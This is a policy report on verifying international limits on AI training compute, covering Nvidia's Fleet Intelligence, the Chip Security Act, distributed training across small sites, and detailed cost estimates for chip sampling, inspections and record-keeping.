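Nvidia already has software that does part of this. In December 2025 it launched Fleet Intelligence, an optional service promoted as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health of their chips. The customer installs a small program that sends measurements to Nvidia, which uses attestation to confirm cryptographically that the chips and their software are intact. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, the service estimates a chip's rough location partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer this feature first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than earlier generations.

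*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will be able to verify chips' identities and locations during inspections by the US export-control agency, and will carry out physical checks after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

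That is about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. The software is also weakest against the usual method of smuggling, in which a shell company buys chips legally, sends them on to China and disappears, because such a company has no reason to install it. Nvidia would have to notice that chips it had sold never reported in, and then act on it. Nvidia also runs the servers and issues the keys, which is a problem for an agreement between states. China would be unlikely to accept an American company's word for where American chips are, and would worry about letting that company monitor chips in Chinese data centres.

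### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A revised version passed its committee 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

Press reports tend to describe it as a tracking law. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, for example, write that chipmakers would have to know where their advanced AI processors are and report any suspected diversion. The legislative text leaves more choice. A draft on the website of the House Rules Committee lists several acceptable mechanisms, including:

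- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certification by an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if the company keeps secure control of them;
- location checks based on signal delay, which the draft calls "ping-based".

The committee's version requires neither tracking technology nor a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It also lets the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expects the export-control agency to need only ten more full-time employees for its work under the bill, which includes rule-making, licensing and reports to Congress. The agency would therefore have to leave most of the checking to companies.

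The industry has softened its opposition. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested and potentially infeasible", according to Infobae. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, although they never put this in writing.

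Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill's inclusion in the annual defence bill, after House and Senate leaders. This removed the last known obstacle before a final vote. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Under the agreed version, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

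The Act would have large gaps as a chip directory for an international agreement. It covers exports, so it leaves out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up. It also leaves out chips made in China. Infobae also notes that the government could learn that a chip had been diverted but could not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before connecting.

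### Training spread over many sites

An owner who fears satellites will find one large data centre can split a training run across many small ones. Because the connections between sites are slow, the run needs more compute to reach the same result, so the owner must use more chips or train for longer.

How much extra depends on the method, the model and the connections. The table shows what different losses would mean for a run that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one site, if the owner wants to finish within a year and puts 1,000 H100s at each location:

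| Efficiency compared with a single site | H100s needed | Sites of about 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,900 | 16 |
| 80% | 19,800 | 20 |
| 50% | 31,700 | 32 |
| 25% | 63,400 | 64 |

At half the efficiency, the owner needs 32 sites, each about a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. A list of large facilities would contain none of them. Adding smaller facilities to the list helps, but quickly increases the number of buildings to check. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could take part in a large distributed run, and conclude that monitoring even relatively small data centres may be necessary against a state willing to hide its work.

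By contrast, dispersal makes a chip register harder to evade. To stay off the register, the owner has to obtain 31,700 unrecorded chips instead of 15,900, and a seller, a shipper or an investigator could notice any of the purchases. If the chips are on the register, dispersal doesn't protect them from a random draw, and their larger number makes the draw more likely to include one.

This is one of the reasons that Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They also argue that covert sites may be hard to detect, that chips are closer to the activity the rules are meant to limit, and that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They still recommend watching both chips and data centres, and the Verifier can check the two lists against each other. If the register assigns a million chips to a country and inspectors find only 960,000 at its declared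 sites, the Verifier knows that 40,000 are somewhere else, even if the building doesn't appear in any satellite image.

Dispersed sites also have to exchange data. One full set of corrections for a model with a trillion 16-bit weights is two terabytes, and each site must send and receive about that much data repeatedly for months. A network operator could notice regular transfers of that size between unremarkable buildings, although encryption would hide their contents and a company could explain them as backups. A foreign Verifier would need the operator's help or good intelligence to detect them.

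## What would each regime cost?

Nobody has run either regime, so any account of their costs has to combine measured figures, estimates calculated from real data, and assumptions. A useful test case is the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, or $48 a day. At that price, a year of computing time on all these chips is worth about $350 billion, so verification costs $3.5 billion for every 1% of that time it uses.

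### Replacing chips, adding devices or waiting

The largest possible cost is replacing chips whose security features turn out to be too weak. The RAND working paper gives the example of replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for a total of $120 billion. The price dates from 2023, and four million is roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped that year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, which would raise the total to $125 billion. The stock of chips has grown far more than the price, and replacing all 20 million H100-equivalents at the 2023 price would cost $600 billion.

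A cheaper option is to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think a simple version, which only proves a chip's location, would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit. They give no price, but if we assume each device costs $1,000, equipping 20 million chips would cost $20 billion.

Owners keep buying new chips, so waiting for ones with the necessary features may be cheaper still. Shavit points out that many of these features are already good security practice, which customers may want anyway. The extra cost per chip could then be small, but an agreement would lack reliable logs for several years.

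### How many inspectors?

Shavit estimates that the 232,000 samples in his largest example would require 232 inspectors, assuming each inspects 1,000 chips per year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The sample count comes from a formula, but the rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is a guess, which works out to about two hours per chip. If a full examination takes a little over a day, the rate falls to 200 a year. If inspectors only check identities and read logs, each might manage 20 chips a day, or 5,000 a year.

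| Limit and chip stock | Samples a year | Inspectors at 200 chips each | At 1,000 | At 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2025 | 3,100 | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, end of 2025 | 153,000 | 765 | 153 | 31 |
| About 10²⁵ FLOP, Shavit's example | 232,000 | 1,160 | 232 | 47 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 7,500 | 1,500 | 300 |

The slow rate seems more realistic for liquid-cooled trays that staff have to connect to a compatible rack, test and examine for tampering. Shavit suggests that companies practise inspections with governments and non-profits, which would replace his guess with a measured figure.

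Recruiting inspectors could be harder than paying them. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. A laboratory system with 765 inspectors would have to train technicians for most of the work and reserve the few experts for suspicious chips.

### What one sample costs

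If an inspector costs $500,000 a year, including travel, offices and support staff, and checks 200 chips a year, that is $2,500 per chip. Taking the hardware out of use costs more, because the owner has to ship a tray of four chips and may have to stop the other 68 in the rack.

| Item | Cost per sampled chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's time | $2,500 | Assumed |
| Sealing, transport and laboratory equipment | $10,000 | Assumed |
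| Four chips away for 30 days | $5,760 | Estimated from the rental price and an assumed absence |
| 68 other chips idle for one day | $3,264 | Estimated from the rental price and an assumed stoppage |
| **Total** | **$21,524** | |

At this rate, the 3,100 samples for a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost $67 million a year, and the 153,000 for 10²⁵ FLOP cost $3.3 billion. Raising an inspector's output from 200 chips to 5,000 saves only $2,400 per sample, so this number, which Shavit had to guess, matters a good deal for hiring but little for the budget.

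The budget depends much more on whether the Verifier returns the trays or replaces them with new ones. Four new chips cost $120,000, which raises the cost per sample to about $136,000. The yearly cost is then $420 million for the higher limit and $21 billion for the lower one. The Verifier could recover part of this by using the old trays in its trusted clusters or selling them to buyers less worried about tampering.

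If the laboratory also took apart 1,000 chips a year, the lost hardware would cost $30 million.

### Keeping and checking the records

All monitored chips have to keep records, including chips that no inspector ever sees. Shavit lists three running costs: pauses for saving snapshots and checkpoints, storage, and the compute for re-running parts of the training. He expects all three to grow roughly in proportion to the owner's total compute. He thinks owners would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead. For the whole stock of chips, 1% would be $3.5 billion a year and 20% would be $70 billion.

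Very large runs could lose a lot of time to the pauses. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, a run on 100,000 chips has 10,000 pauses a day. If each lasts one second and holds up all the other chips, the run loses 11.6% of its time. A run on 10,000 chips would lose 1.2%. The one-second pause is an assumption, because nobody has built the firmware needed to measure it.

Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut the loss on 100,000 chips to 1.2% and save the owner about $180 million a year. The Verifier would need 3.7 times as many samples, but for a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra 8,400 or so would cost about $180 million worldwide, so the savings at a single large site would pay for them all. Shavit's snapshot rate suits runs on thousands of chips better than runs on hundreds of thousands.

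Storage is cheap by comparison. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. At that price, the drives for 20 million chips would cost about $650 million if every snapshot filled 80 gigabytes, the whole memory of an H100, and owners kept snapshots for 90 days. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing users' prompts for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing them.

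For training checkpoints, the cheapest choice lies between storing very few and storing very many. Consider a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, trained for a million steps. Each checkpoint takes up two terabytes. By Shavit's figures the training takes 1.47 million chip-days, worth $71 million. If the Verifier re-runs 300 random segments, the costs are:

| Steps between checkpoints | Drives | Re-running 300 segments | Total |
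|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.1 million | $21.2 million | $21.3 million |
| 100 | $0.9 million | $2.1 million | $3.0 million |
| 10 | $9.0 million | $0.2 million | $9.2 million |

The middle option costs about 4% as much as the training run. A trusted cluster of about 120 H100s could do the re-runs in a year. Storage would cost several times more if the owner also had to save the optimizer's running state, which Shavit considers necessary for common training methods.

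### What existing inspectorates do

The IAEA provides the best measured figures for staff time. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear sites and applied safeguards in 190 states. In 2023, its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages about 50 days for each of the 280 inspectors it had in 2021, and nearly five inspector-days per activity. Inspectors also have to travel, prepare and write reports. If each chip inspector spent 50 days a year at data centres, they would have to check 20 chips a day there to reach Shavit's 1,000 a year.

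Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from small samples of uranium or plutonium and from particles they pick up by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. The samples go to the International Atomic Energy Agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and the agency sends some on to a network of laboratories in member states. The plant can keep running without this material, but a chip taken as a sample is a working machine, and shipping it costs the owner money for as long as it is away.

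Verifying AI training requires paying for logs, because a finished computation doesn't leave traces the way nuclear material does. A few particles on a wall can show years later that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a good method for disputed results. Its inspectors can divide a sample, leave a portion with the inspected state, and send sealed portions to at least two designated laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests. A chip can't be divided, but two laboratories could examine it in turn, as long as neither destroys it. That would roughly double the laboratory work and keep the tray away for longer.

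The proficiency tests carry over better. An agency could send laboratories a mix of untouched chips and chips that experts had tampered with, then count how many the laboratories identified correctly. The results would also give the Verifier the detection rate it needs to decide how many chips to sample.

Missile treaties relied on far fewer visits. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year, and the visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) instead reports 18 inspections a year between the two countries from 2011 to 2022. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. With a quota of 18, inspectors could visit nearly all the sites of an owner with 20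 data centres in a year, but only 7% of those in a country with 250.

The INF Treaty also let the Americans station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets do the same at Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. Votkinsk had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one that looked similar, so the Americans had to examine the missiles that left the factory. Scher and Thiergart cite the later START treaty's rules on such monitoring as a precedent for watching data-centre entrances. The method also suits chip factories, because their products leave through known exits. At a data centre it covers only the chips, since a forbidden model can be sent out over a network cable.

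### Visits and instruments

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. The figure is from 2024 or earlier and includes sites without AI chips. Visiting each four times a year would take 2,000 visits. At the IAEA's pace, this would require about 190 inspectors, who would cost $95 million a year at the assumed $500,000 each.

That pace may be too fast for a thorough visit. If inspectors open 230 trays to look for replicas, and a team of two needs half an hour per tray, a visit takes 29 inspector-days. The Verifier would then need about 1,150 inspectors, at a total cost of $575 million a year.

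Opening trays also stops machines. If 20 million chips were spread over 500 sites, each site would average 40,000 chips, and 230 trays chosen at random at each site would be in about 190 different racks. If each of those racks stood idle for a day, the lost time would be worth $1.3 billion a year worldwide, or $54 million if technicians could restart a rack within an hour. A trial at one data centre could measure how long racks stay idle.

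Stationing inspectors permanently avoids most of the stoppages but requires more staff. Keeping two on duty around the clock takes about ten people, who would cost about $5 million a year per site. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the operating cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $1 billion a year, so the inspectors would add 0.5%. At a 10-megawatt site with proportional operating costs, they would add 50%. A permanent presence therefore makes sense at the largest sites but would be too expensive at small ones.

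Instruments vary even more in price. Scaling Cankaya's single-site estimates up to 20 million chips gives about $90 million for taps at site boundaries and $1.9 billion to $14 billion for taps between chips. Baker and colleagues expect precise accounting to require one sensor or tap per chip, and suggest one per rack where the Verifier can accept larger errors. At an assumed $200 per sensor, one for every chip would cost $4 billion and one for every 72-chip rack about $56 million. Scher and Thiergart think producing sensors for a few million chips could take many months or a couple of years.

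### The bill beside the data centres

The table assumes 20 million H100-equivalents and, for the per-facility regime, four visits a year to 500 sites. Costs are yearly unless marked "once".

| Cost | Per-chip, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP limit | Per-chip, 10²⁵ FLOP limit | Per-facility | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware changes (once) | $20 billion for added devices, $600 billion for new chips | Same | None for counting chips | Device price assumed, chip price from the market |
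| Inspectors | $8 million | $380 million | $95–575 million | Estimated, with assumed salaries |
| Laboratory and transport, or instruments | $31 million | $1.5 billion | $90 million to $14 billion for taps (once) | Laboratory assumed, taps estimated |
| Chip time lost to inspections | $28 million | $1.4 billion | Up to $1.3 billion | Estimated, with assumed stoppages |
| Pauses for snapshots | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | None | Assumed 1% of chip time |
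| Storage of snapshots (once) | $650 million | $650 million | None | Estimated |
| Re-running segments | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion if inspectors check declared work | Assumed 1% of chip time |

The only measured figures behind the table are the IAEA's field days, visits and staff, and the market prices of chips and drives. The totals could easily be several times too high or too low. But the rows differ enough to show that sampling chips to verify a high limit costs very little, while recording and checking the work of every chip costs billions.

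These sums are small compared with the cost of building the data centres. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a construction cost of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which Scher and Thiergart use for H100s, this is about $45,000 to $78,000 per chip, or $0.9 trillion to $1.6 trillion for 20 million chips. The $67 million for sampling under the higher limit is 0.02% of the yearly value of the chips' time. Pauses and re-runs together take 2% of that time.

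Cheating would also be expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that secretly developing a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under proposed treaty rules would cost roughly $441 million. Spending on that scale leaves a trail of purchases that investigators can follow. But a state that expects a decisive advantage from a forbidden model would probably pay that much.

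### What makes the costs grow

With a fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.6-fold increase in the stock of chips would raise the yearly cost of sampling them from $3.3 billion to $8.6 billion. If the limit grew with the stock, the cost would stay the same. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, sampling would cost $33 billion a year, and about six million chips, nearly a third of the stock, would be away for a month each.

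The costs of pauses, snapshot storage and chip-level sensors rise with each chip added. Lowering the limit doesn't change these costs if the owner already monitors all its chips.

Visits cost more as the number of sites grows. Doubling the chips in one building barely changes the inspectors' workload, because they still open about 230 trays. Lowering the limit on training compute would add sites to visit, because smaller ones could then carry out a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of data centres above one megawatt. Visiting 5,000 of them four times a year would take about 1,900 inspectors at the IAEA's pace and cost $930 million.

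Governments could reduce that number by moving chips into fewer buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Colossus 1 cost $46,500 per chip, including about $30,000 for the chip itself, which leaves $16,500 for everything else. Moving a million chips into new buildings could therefore cost up to $16.5 billion, or less if the servers and network equipment moved with them.
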